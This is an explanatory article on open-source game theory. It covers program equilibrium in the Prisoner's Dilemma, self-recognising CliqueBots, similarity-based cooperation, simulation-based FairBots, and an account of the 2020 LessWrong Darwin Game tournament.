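# Cooperation between programs that read each other's code, and how it depends on the mix of opponents

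## The Prisoner's Dilemma when programs can read each other

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet if both do so, both end up worse off than if neither had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), most accounts credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950.

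Later researchers studied a version in which each player writes a computer program to pick a move, and each program can read the other's code before picking. This makes cooperation possible between self-interested players who meet only once, though how well a program does depends on the other players' programs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this area open-source game theory. They have in mind applications to software agents that deal with each other and to human institutions, such as companies that can read one another's bylaws.

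### The game with blind moves

In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Staying silent means cooperating with the other prisoner (C), and confessing means defecting (D). Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. The worked examples below use T=3, R=2, P=1 and S=0, as does Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). Each cell of the table lists Row's payoff first, then Column's.

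| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Row has to move without any information about Column. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The same reasoning holds for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

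Row's best choice doesn't depend on what Row believes about Column. Suppose Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2*q*, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + 2*q*. Defecting is better by exactly 1 for every value of *q*, so a player who has to choose without reading the opponent's code will defect however much they learn about the habits of the population.

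Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperation anyway in 1966, and Douglas Hofstadter revived his argument in 1983. They argued that if both players are perfectly rational and have the same information, they will reason in the same way and make the same move. The only possible outcomes are then 2 each and 1 each, so a rational player should cooperate. Howard found this argument unusual, since it seems to treat one player's choice as settling what the other player does. He left aside the questions about free will and causation that it raises and replaced the people with computer programs, because one can simply check whether two programs are the same.

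### The program game

A program game built on the Prisoner's Dilemma runs as follows:

1. Each player writes a program and submits it, without knowing what the other has written. From here on the players can't intervene.
2. Each program receives the full text of the other program as its input.
3. Each program runs and returns C or D. Some versions of the game also let a program pick its move at random, with probabilities that its author has chosen.
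4. The two moves take effect together, and the players get the payoffs in the table.

Critch and colleagues write the outcome of a game between programs A and B as a pair, consisting of what A returns when given B's code and what B returns when given A's code. This is still a one-shot game with simultaneous moves, so neither program sees the other's move before choosing its own. Each sees only the code that determines the other's move, and has to work out the move from that code.

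*Program Equilibrium*, a 2004 paper by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, traces the idea that programs can read each other to John von Neumann's 1945 report on computer design. A program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare with their own. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open their space, but each would most like to keep their own closed while using the other's.

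The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always returns C, and DefectBot always returns D. When they meet, CooperateBot earns 0 and DefectBot earns 3. If players could submit only these two programs, the program game would be the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and DefectBot would be the right choice.

That changes once some opponents react to what they read. CooperateBot earns 2 and DefectBot earns 1 against an opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot's exact text and defects against everything else. The dominance argument fails because it compares Row's two moves while holding Column's move fixed. In the program game, swapping one program for another also changes the input to the opponent's program, which may change the opponent's move.

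No program is the best choice against every opponent. For any program A, somebody could write a spoiler that defects against A's exact text and cooperates with every other text. A earns at most 1 against this spoiler, while any other program that returns a move earns at least 2. Howard wrote, more cautiously, that there "may not be a best program for all populations of opponents".

The rules also have to cover programs that never return a move. An obvious way to use the opponent's code is to run it and see what it does, but if both programs do this, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, and neither ever finishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a related case, in which no pair of moves satisfies both programs because one tries to make the same move as its opponent and the other tries to make the opposite move.

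There are several ways to handle programs that might never answer. Howard required every program to answer within a fixed time or number of steps. Tennenholtz used a small programming language without loops, in which every program halts, and gave any player who submits an invalid program a payoff worse than any in the game itself. A third option is to assign a default move to programs that fail to answer. If the default is D, a program that hangs makes the same move as DefectBot.

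Howard also considered a looser rule, under which a program may run for any length of time provided that it eventually stops. A program could then simulate its opponent for up to N steps. Another program with a larger N could predict the first, a third could predict the second, and so on without end, so no program could predict all the others.

### Program equilibrium

Howard's main result concerned a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. He called it MIRROR, but it is now known as CliqueBot. Just before his article was printed, Howard discovered that Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard credited the idea to the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's full text) written on their foreheads. In 1998 Ariel Rubinstein extended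 the result from the Prisoner's Dilemma to two-player games in general. Tennenholtz then gave the idea its present name and proved a general theorem about it.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of moves, so neither player would gain by submitting a different program. Let U₁(A, B) and U₂(A, B) be the expected payoffs of the first and second players when the first submits A and the second submits B. The pair (A, B) is a program equilibrium if no program A′ makes U₁(A′, B) greater than U₁(A, B), and no program B′ makes U₂(A, B′) greater than U₂(A, B).

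Two identical CliqueBots meet this condition. Each checks that the other's text matches its own, so both cooperate and each player earns 2. If one player submits a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. So neither player has a reason to switch, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome of a game played only once.

Tennenholtz also showed that, in games with any number of players, a list of payoffs (one per player) can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and individually rational. It is feasible if the players can get these payoffs on average by each randomising independently over their moves. It is individually rational if each player gets at least their minimax payoff, which is the most they could get if everyone else were trying to keep their payoff down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is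 1, because the harshest thing an opponent can do is defect, and the best reply to defection earns 1.

In the proof, the players agree to submit the same program, which contains each player's part and a punishment for each player. The program compares the other program's text with its own. If the texts match, it plays its owner's part. Otherwise, it plays the move that limits the other player to the minimax payoff. Since the agreed payoffs are at least that high, neither player gains by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz noted the resemblance to the folk theorems for repeated games, where the threat of punishment in later rounds can sustain cooperation. The program game has no later rounds, but the program can detect a departure from the agreement in the other program's text before it moves.

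We can work out the whole set for the payoffs used here. Suppose Row cooperates with probability *a* and Column with probability *b*. Row's expected payoff is then 1 − *a* + 2*b* and Column's is 1 − *b* + 2*a*, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Both players get at least 1 as long as *b* is at least half of *a* and *a* is at least half of *b*. Every pair of probabilities in that range corresponds to some program equilibrium.

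This range includes full cooperation, which gives each player 2, and full defection, which gives each player 1. It also includes lopsided agreements. If Row cooperates half the time and Column always cooperates, Row averages 2.5 and Column averages 1. Column gets no more than it could with DefectBot, but it can't gain by leaving the agreement, because Row's program would respond by defecting.

### What an equilibrium leaves open

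The equilibrium condition isn't enough for a player to decide which program to submit, because it only covers whether the player could do better against a given opponent's program. A player who knows that the opponent has submitted a particular CliqueBot should submit the same text, and one who knows that the opponent has submitted DefectBot can't get more than 1. But in the program game the players submit without seeing each other's choice, and the condition doesn't help them guess which program they will face.

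There are also too many program equilibria for the concept to single out one outcome. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium, for example, because neither player can get the other's DefectBot to cooperate by changing their own program. Every outcome that was stable in the original game remains stable, and Tennenholtz's theorem adds a range of others.

Both players prefer 2 each to 1 each, so they will plausibly aim for mutual cooperation, but they may write different programs to achieve it. Howard pointed out that adding a few spaces to a self-recognising program produces a different self-recognising program, and the two will defect against each other. Each player then gets 1, even though either program would form a cooperative equilibrium with an exact copy of itself.

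Critch and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether an equilibrium describes how designers behave, since that requires designers to foresee what their programs will do when they meet. They show that even a single game between two short, fully specified programs can have a counterintuitive outcome. They think it makes little sense to model designers as being in equilibrium if designers often get such outcomes wrong.

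The condition also compares a program with possible replacements against only one particular opponent, so it doesn't cover how the program does against others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Danielson instead sought to design agents that play well against a variety of likely opponents. This approach requires knowing which opponents are likely.

### The opponent mix

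The opponent mix is the share of each kind of program in the population that opponents come from. If there are *n* kinds, the mix is a list of shares *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ* that add up to 1. Write *u*(A, *j*) for what program A earns against a program of kind *j*. The expected payoff of A is then its average over the mix:

E(A) = *x*₁ *u*(A, 1) + *x*₂ *u*(A, 2) + … + *xₙ* *u*(A, *n*)

Howard gave a small example of such a calculation. Five DefectBots and five CliqueBots enter a tournament, and every entrant plays every other entrant once. Each DefectBot earns 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot earns 2 against each of the four other CliqueBots and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13, or about 1.44 per game.

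The mix of opponents can also change which of two programs earns more on average. Suppose 60% of opponents are conditional cooperators, which cooperate when they establish that the opponent will cooperate with them, and the rest are DefectBots. CooperateBot earns 2 against a conditional cooperator and 0 against a DefectBot, for an average of 1.2. DefectBot earns 1 against either. If only 40% of opponents are conditional cooperators, CooperateBot's average falls to 0.8, while DefectBot still earns 1. A player choosing between these two programs therefore needs an estimate of the population, whereas with blind moves defection was ahead by the same margin for every *q*.

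The formula assumes that a player's choice of program carries no information about the opponent's, which isn't always true. If two designers learned from the same textbook, their programs are more likely to match than the overall shares would suggest, somewhat like the two similar reasoners in Rapoport's argument. The right weights are then the shares among the opponents that this particular program tends to meet. This happens to a small degree in Howard's tournament, because no entrant plays itself. A CliqueBot has four CliqueBots among its nine opponents, while a DefectBot has five CliqueBots among its nine.

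## Cooperating only with identical or similar programs

The simplest way to get cooperation in the program game is to submit CliqueBot. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues chose this name in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* because the program's exact copies form a "clique". CliqueBot needs its own text as well as the opponent's to recognise a copy.

### CliqueBot line by line

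Some versions of the game hand each program both texts, so CliqueBot only has to compare its two inputs. Under the rules described earlier, though, a program receives only the opponent's text. Its author can't simply paste a copy of the program into itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. The usual solution is a quine, which is a program that rebuilds its own text from a template. Here is a CliqueBot of this kind in the programming language Python:

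```
t = 't = %r\ndef move(opponent):\n    me = t %% t\n    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"\n'
def move(opponent):
    me = t % t
    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"
```

The first line stores a template, `t`, which is the text of the whole program with a gap, written `%r`, where the template itself should go. The second line takes the opponent's text as input. The third line fills the gap in `t` with a quoted copy of `t` and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. The result, `me`, is the program's full text, including its first line. The last line compares the two texts character by character and returns the move.

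Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, guarantees that authors can write programs that use their own source code in any general-purpose programming language. CliqueBot compares its code with the opponent's and never runs the opponent's program. The comparison takes a limited number of steps, so CliqueBot always returns a move.

### Why CliqueBot is stable and safe

Let K be the text of a particular CliqueBot. K defects against every other text, so when both players use K, switching to any other program lowers a player's payoff by at least 1. Two copies of K therefore form a program equilibrium.

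This makes a pair of CliqueBots a strict equilibrium, meaning that a player who switches to another program does worse. A pair of DefectBots is also an equilibrium, but not a strict one, because a player could switch to CliqueBot and still earn 1.

LaVictoire and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which runs the same instructions on the same input and so cooperates too. It therefore earns at least 1 against every opponent. DefectBot is also unexploitable, because it never cooperates. The two programs make different moves only when the opponent is a copy of CliqueBot.

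### When the texts differ

The same strictness makes cooperation fragile. Renaming `me` to `mine` in one copy of the program above stops the two copies from cooperating, as do the extra spaces in Howard's example. LaVictoire and colleagues note that two CliqueBots would also fail to recognise each other if they encoded programs as numbers in different ways.

This matters most when separate groups of programmers settle on different texts. Each program cooperates with copies of itself and defects against the rest, so two programs with different texts earn 1 each when they meet. In a large population split evenly between *k* such texts, a CliqueBot earns 2 in one game out of *k* and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1 + 1/*k*. The average is 1.5 with two groups and 1.1 with ten. LaVictoire and colleagues compare such a population to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

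Programmers can partly fix this by normalising the code before comparing it. A normaliser N takes a program and returns a standard version of it, for example by deleting comments, making the spacing uniform and renaming variables in order of appearance. The revised CliqueBot cooperates if N(opponent) equals N(itself).

Comparing normalised text is safe only if any two programs with the same normalised text make the same move on every input. Suppose this holds and the revised CliqueBot, K, meets an opponent A with N(A) = N(K). K cooperates because the normalised texts match. A also cooperates, because it makes the same move on reading K as K would, and K cooperates with itself. The earlier proof then works with "same normalised text" in place of "same text". If the condition fails, somebody may be able to write a program that passes the comparison and then defects.

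Normalising doesn't help two authors who wrote the same strategy in substantially different ways. No normaliser that satisfies the safety condition can catch every such case, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically. Normalising also doesn't help two groups that chose different normalisers, since the normaliser is part of each program's text. CliqueBot would still defect against programs that behave differently from it but would have cooperated with it.

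Another patch is to give the program a list of other programs to cooperate with. But adding a list changes the program's own text, so an ordinary CliqueBot on the list will defect because that text doesn't match its own, and the program will earn 0. The author can therefore safely list only programs that would cooperate with the new version. LaVictoire and colleagues consider this approach brittle because authors still have to anticipate one another's programs.

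### Cooperating below a threshold of difference

Exact and normalised comparison both give a yes-or-no answer. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) instead studied programs that each learn a single number for how different the two programs are. They argue that this is more realistic than full access to code. For instance, two companies might know that their systems came from the same code base without being able to read either system in full.

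In their model, each player submits a policy, which is a rule that turns the perceived difference *d* into a move. A threshold policy cooperates if *d* is at most some number θ and defects otherwise. In the main example, the players can choose only their thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂. Each policy then observes

*d* = |θ₁ − θ₂| + *Z*

where *Z* is random noise, drawn separately for each player. Suppose *Z* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4. The true difference is 1/4. The first policy cooperates if *Z* is at most 1/4, and the second if *Z* is at most 1/2, so they cooperate with probabilities 1/4 and 1/2. With the payoffs used here, the first player expects 1.75 and the second expects 1.

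The player with the lower threshold does better in that game, which seems to suggest that each player should undercut the other. But undercutting also makes the policies less similar. Suppose both thresholds are 1, so both policies always cooperate, and Row considers lowering its threshold to 1 − δ, where δ is at most 1/2. The true difference becomes δ. Row now cooperates with probability 1 − 2δ and Column with probability 1 − δ. Row's expected payoff is

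1 − (1 − 2δ) + 2(1 − δ) = 2

which is what Row had before. A larger cut leaves Row with less than 2, and so does raising the threshold. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, though only just. Oesterheld and colleagues write *G* for the reward R and *G* + 1 for T, keeping P=1 and S=0. Row's payoff after a small cut is then *G* − (*G* − 2)δ. If *G* is above 2, undercutting costs Row something. If *G* is below 2, undercutting pays and the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

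Even when *G* is at least 2, there are equilibria other than full cooperation. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with a probability equal to the threshold. Any pair of thresholds at or below 0 is also an equilibrium, and both players then always defect.

The shape of the noise also matters. If *G* is 2 and the noise follows a bell curve, the players must share a threshold no higher than the peak of the curve. Each then cooperates at most half the time, so neither averages more than 1.5. The amount of noise doesn't matter in this model, because players can double their thresholds when the noise doubles and get the same results.

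### What a similarity measure can support

The main theorem in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* is that an outcome of a two-player game can arise in equilibrium under some measure of difference exactly when it is individually rational. Tennenholtz's theorem gives the same condition for programs with full access to each other's code, so a single number describing how much the programs differ can support the same outcomes.

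The proof resembles the one for full code access, except that the measure replaces the text comparison. The players agree on a pair of policies. Each policy plays its part of the agreement if *d* is at most 1/2 and punishes the other player otherwise. The measure is 0 for the agreed pair and 1 if either player submits a different policy.

However, such a measure need not track similarity in the ordinary sense. In one of the paper's examples, with the payoffs used here, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates two-thirds of the time, for payoffs of about 1.33 and 2.33. To support this outcome, the measure has to rate two different policies as alike and two exact copies of the first player's policy as different.

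Oesterheld and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem about more natural measures. They require that the measure treats the two players symmetrically and that a policy never looks more similar to another policy than to its own copy. A player must also always be able to make any move while looking as different from the opponent as the measure allows. The game must be symmetric, and each move must add a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the other player does. The Prisoner's Dilemma here qualifies, since defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff and cooperating adds 2 to the other's.

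Under these conditions, if an equilibrium gives the players unequal payoffs, another equilibrium is at least as good for both and better for one. The best equilibrium, if there is one, gives both the same payoff. Roughly, this is because a player who gets less could submit a copy of the other player's policy. This result removes the unequal agreements that full code access allows, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

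### Learning to cooperate with similar programs

Learning programs may not find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. To test whether they do, Oesterheld and colleagues built a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's move is a function with ten inputs and three outputs. One function stands for full cooperation and another for full defection, and a move counts as more cooperative the closer it is to the first. The payoffs were T=0, R=−1, P=−5 and S=−6.

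The policies were small neural networks with about 9,000 adjustable parameters. Each network received a noisy measure of how far its outputs were from the other network's outputs on a set of test inputs. The two networks then took turns learning, with one making small changes that raised its own payoff while the other stayed fixed.

When the networks started from random parameters, they generally ended up defecting. The average payoff over 26 runs was −5.257, slightly worse than mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues explain this as a bootstrapping problem. Cooperating only with similar policies is a good reply to an opponent that does the same, but until the opponent has learned to do so, defection is the best reply.

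They then added a pretraining stage in which each network learned, before the networks played each other, to do well both against its own copy and against randomly generated policies. This taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when it was large. In 26 of 28 runs, the pretrained networks reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff was about −2.77, a little closer to the payoff for mutual cooperation than to the payoff for mutual defection, and the two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average.

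The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining but quickly became less cooperative when they trained against each other. Learning to tell copies from random networks may also prepare them poorly for telling a cooperative opponent from a well-trained selfish one. The researchers also tried LOLA, a method in which each learner accounts for how its changes will affect the other's learning. LOLA sometimes led to cooperation without pretraining, but the same settings could succeed or fail depending on the random starting point.

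All of this requires the similarity measure to depend on the policies themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast such a measure with tags, which are labels that a player can attach to any policy. If programs cooperate with everyone who has a certain tag, a player can attach the tag and still defect. In a two-player game with tags alone, both players therefore defect in every equilibrium. A shared piece of code is more than a tag only if it determines what the program does.

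### The Darwin Game

In October 2020, members of the online forum LessWrong tried to form a coalition based on shared code for a tournament that a user called lsusr had announced in *The Darwin Game* (2020). Each program started with 100 copies in a pool, and the organiser paired the copies at random for matches of at least 100 turns. After each round, a program's share of all the points became its share of the next round's pool. Programs could read their opponents' source code.

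On each turn, both programs picked a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program earned its own number. Otherwise, both earned nothing. One participant remarked that serious programs rarely needed any moves except 2 and 3, which give these payoffs:

| | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Row plays 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

The best reply to an aggressive 3 is 2, so this isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. The two programs' combined score is highest when one plays 2 and the other plays 3. If they alternate these moves over many turns, each averages 2.5 per turn. A program that met its own copy automatically received 2.5 per turn.

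A player called Vanilla_cabs proposed that participants submit versions of a shared program, CloneBot. In a similar game that the blogger Zvi described in 2017, a group of players cooperated with each other and attacked outsiders, but one member played both sides and exploited the group. Vanilla_cabs wrote that there was "no way to cheat" CloneBot, because it would check the opponent's code.

The agreement required at least six members, and ten signed up. Clones would alternate 2 and 3 with each other from the first turn, using a rule based on their code and the round number to decide who started with 3. They would become more aggressive towards outsiders as the game went on. From round 90, each clone would switch to its payload, a section of code its owner had written, and the members would compete with each other.

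*The Darwin Game—Rounds 1 to 2* (2020) recounts that a player called Measure considered the clique "a straightforward example of a bad equilibrium". Measure thought that everyone would prefer no clique, but that each player would be better off joining once one existed. Measure also asked members how surprised they would be if somebody got past the code check.

Because the clones had different payloads, their check couldn't require identical texts. It first normalised both programs, partly by converting tabs to spaces and making the line breaks uniform. Everything before the payload then had to match exactly. Every line after that point had to begin with at least eight spaces, which was meant to keep members from adding code outside the payload.

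An early version had a hole that let members use the payload to replace other parts of the program. Vanilla_cabs later said they had left it in on purpose to see who would report it. About three members saw the code early, and only one reported the hole. Another, Taleuntum, had planned to exploit it but submitted a genuine clone after Vanilla_cabs closed it.

A player called Multicore joined the clique intending to get around the check, and found a way after more than eight hours of work. The check split each program into lines using a standard Python function that treats a rarely used character, the group separator, as a line break. Python doesn't treat it as a line break when it runs a program. Starting at a comment in the shared code, Multicore replaced the line breaks with group separators.

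After normalisation, Multicore's text matched CloneBot's. But Python treated the rest of the shared code as one long comment and ran Multicore's own code instead, so the shared code served as a tag. The normaliser had failed the safety condition because two programs with the same normalised text behaved differently.

Multicore's program, EarlyBirdMimicBot, was designed to alternate 2 and 3 with the clones until round 90, so a clone earned as much against it as against another clone. It betrayed them by playing differently against outsiders. The clones grew more aggressive towards other programs, while EarlyBirdMimicBot could keep cooperating with any that cooperated back and exploit very simple ones. It could therefore collect more points than the clones and take over their share of the pool.

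EarlyBirdMimicBot won the official game, according to *The Darwin Game—Conclusion* (2020). It took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 and was the only program left after round 1,208. One of the other nine clique members never submitted a program, and none of the clones survived to round 90. Programs by the players Insub and Zvi came second and third, and neither read its opponent's code. Insub's program started with 2, copied the opponent's last move whenever the two players' numbers had added up to 5, and otherwise picked at random between two moves.

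It is hard to say how much of the victory came from getting around the check. Multicore had persuaded two people who lacked time for a serious entry to submit programs that gave way to EarlyBirdMimicBot. Zvi pointed out that an early lead tends to grow, because a program with more copies in the pool meets itself more often and gets the automatic 2.5. The organiser had also run the tournament twice before with faulty software, and a clone won one of those runs.

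## Testing the opponent by running it

Instead of comparing texts, a program can run the opponent's program and see which move it makes. The simplest program of this kind runs the opponent and copies its move:

```
def move(opponent):
    return run(opponent, me)
```

Here `me` is the program's own text, which it can rebuild as CliqueBot does, and `run(opponent, me)` runs the opponent's program with that text as input. This copier cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot and CliqueBot. Someone who knows they face the copier earns 2 by submitting CooperateBot and 1 by submitting DefectBot, so they have good reason to cooperate.

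### Why plain copying never ends

When two copiers meet, they get stuck in the endless loop described earlier, because neither ever picks a move of its own.

A time limit isn't enough to fix this. Suppose each copier stops a simulation after N steps and defects if it has no answer by then. The simulated B must wait N steps for its own simulation before answering, so it always runs out of time, and both copiers defect. If they cooperate by default instead, two copiers cooperate, but an opponent can idle for N steps, then defect and earn 3.

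No cleverer method of prediction works for every opponent either. Suppose a program called Predict always finishes and correctly gives the move that any program A makes on reading any program B. Then somebody could write another program, Contrary, that runs Predict to find its own move against its current opponent and then makes the opposite move. Contrary always returns a move, because Predict always finishes, but that move is never the one Predict gave, so Predict can't exist.

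This is a version of the argument that Alan Turing used in 1936 for the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any program will ever stop. If a program could solve the halting problem, Predict would be easy to write, because it could first check that the opponent stops and then run it. The result rules out only a method that works for all opponents, and a program can still predict many of the opponents it is likely to meet.

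### The grounded FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a small change that gets two copiers out of the loop. The program, which I'll call the grounded FairBot, cooperates straight away with a small probability ε and otherwise copies the opponent as before:

```
def move(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent, me)
```

Suppose two grounded FairBots, A and B, meet with ε = 0.05. A draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.62, so it runs B. The simulated B draws 0.31 and runs A. This second A draws 0.03, which is below 0.05, so it returns C. The simulated B copies that move, and the original A copies it in turn. The real B runs its own chain of simulations, which may be longer or shorter. Every chain ends with a program that returns C without running its opponent, and all the programs before it copy that move, so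 both players cooperate and earn 2.

Each run has a probability ε of being the last, so a chain contains 1/ε runs on average. For ε = 0.05 that is 20 runs, counting the original program. A chain could go on forever, but the probability of this is zero.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The immediate cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation to a later one. He showed that other repeated-game strategies can be turned into programs in the same way if they depend only on the opponent's last move, and that the programs inherit properties of those strategies.

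Unlike CliqueBot, the grounded FairBot responds to what the opponent does, so extra spaces or a different coding style make no difference. The two players don't need the same ε. Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that only one of them needs an ε above zero, so a grounded FairBot also cooperates with the plain copier. He also proved that it cooperates with FairBots that test the opponent by proof.

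### What the immediate cooperation costs

Against DefectBot, the grounded FairBot earns S with probability ε and P otherwise, so on average it earns ε(P − S) less than it would by always defecting. With the payoffs used here and ε = 0.05, it earns 0.95 instead of 1, while DefectBot earns 1.1. The grounded FairBot is therefore slightly exploitable, unlike CliqueBot.

If ε is too large, defecting against the grounded FairBot becomes worthwhile. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability *c* when it reads the grounded FairBot's text. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*. Since cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, the opponent expects

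1 − *c* + 2(ε + (1 − ε)*c*) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*c*

If ε is below 1/2, this payoff rises with *c*, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. If ε is exactly 1/2, every *c* earns 2. If ε is above 1/2, always defecting earns 1 + 2ε, which is more than 2. Two grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/2. This limit depends on the payoffs, and Oesterheld gives it as 2/3 for T=4, R=3, P=1 and S=0.

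The equilibrium isn't strict, since a player could switch to CooperateBot and still earn 2. The grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn it 3. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld said it wasn't obvious how bad this is, because a CooperateBot may be part of a larger plan. A player could choose at random from a list of programs in which the first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that defected against CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation.

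Filan replied that people do submit badly written programs to tournaments, and that one would like to exploit them. Oesterheld agreed that trying to exploit them is the better choice in a tournament, where he guessed that perhaps 30% of entries don't work. But simulation makes it hard to tell which opponents are exploitable. An opponent is exploitable if it would still cooperate when the program defects, and running the opponent only shows how it responds to the program as written.

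### More than two players

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows why the natural extension to three players, running both opponents and cooperating if they both do, fails. New simulations start faster than old ones stop, because each program starts two simulations with probability 1 − ε. For ε = 0.05, that makes 1.9 simulations on average at the first level, 3.61 at the second and more than 600 at the tenth.

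Let *h* be the probability that such a program ever finishes. It finishes if it cooperates straight away, or if it starts two simulations and both finish, so

*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*²

The solutions are *h* = 1 and *h* = ε/(1 − ε). For ε below 1/2, the smaller one is correct, because the chance of finishing within any given number of levels never exceeds it. With ε = 0.05, the program finishes about 5% of the time.

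One way around this is to run a single opponent, picked at random. Cooper and colleagues found that this works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1 and each defector keeps 2. Players can punish a defection by defecting too, without needing to know who defected first. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/3. But in some games the punishment has to be aimed at one player, and a simulated opponent's defection doesn't show whether that opponent defected first or was punishing somebody else.

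### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers, so that all the simulations stop together. The position of the first number below ε determines which round of an imaginary repeated game the programs are in. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.03. The third number is the first below 0.05, so each program is in round three. It runs every program, including itself, on the list without its first two numbers, which puts them all in round one. It then runs them on the list without its first number, which puts them in round two. It uses the moves from both rounds to choose its own move.

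This also lets a program use strategies that depend on more than the opponent's last move, such as grim trigger, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects in every later round. The programs would still repeat a huge number of identical simulations, and for small ε their average running time would be infinite even though they are certain to finish. Storing and reusing each result makes the average finite.

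The main theorem is that programs of this kind, if they share random numbers, can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff, including payoffs that players can reach only by coordinating their random choices. The condition on payoffs is nearly the same as in Tennenholtz's theorem, but these programs don't have to compare texts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the theorem covers every agreement in which both players average more than 1.

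In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld acknowledged that this takes more coordination than the original grounded FairBot. The game corresponds to a repeated game only if everyone uses the same list and the same ε. If the values of ε differ, the programs still finish, but their behavior is harder to predict. The programs also have to punish players for using their own random numbers, since the others can't observe those numbers in the same way.

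### Simulation without shared random numbers

If each program has only its own random numbers, it can pass those to the programs it simulates and still make its simulations stop together. But two programs that simulate the same opponent may then get different moves, so one may respond to a defection that did not occur in the other's simulation.

Using separate rather than shared random numbers doesn't reduce the range of agreements in this Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooper and colleagues proved that programs with separate random numbers can still sustain any payoffs above the minimax level, as long as players can reach those payoffs by randomising independently and each player's move adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff. Both conditions hold here for every agreement covered by the theorem for shared random numbers.

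Some other games require two players to act together to punish a defector. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. If the first pirate alone defects, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. The other two can prevent this only if they both hire lawyers, in which case all three get 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, in such a way that each of the other two programs finds a defection in either all of its simulations or none of them. Each detects a defection with probability 3/4, independently of whether the first pirate really defects, and both detect one only 9/16 of the time. If they respond by hiring lawyers, the first pirate averages 10.75, and no other response brings the average down to 10. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium for these programs, although it is when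 they share random numbers.

Cooper and colleagues extended this result to a much broader class of programs that use their opponents' code only by running it. These programs may run their opponents on each other or on other programs in the same class, but not on a program such as CliqueBot, which would reintroduce text comparison. None of them can sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared random numbers, provided a program can't stop the others from finishing simply by changing its moves. Exactly which outcomes the class can sustain is still unknown.

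### Failures in practice

Simulation works even on programs that are too complicated to prove anything about, such as large neural networks, but it can be slow. A smaller ε loses less to DefectBot but leads to longer chains of simulations against other simulators, as the table shows for two grounded FairBots with the same ε.

| ε | Average loss against DefectBot | Average runs per chain | Chains longer than 100 runs |
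|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | almost none |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.6% |
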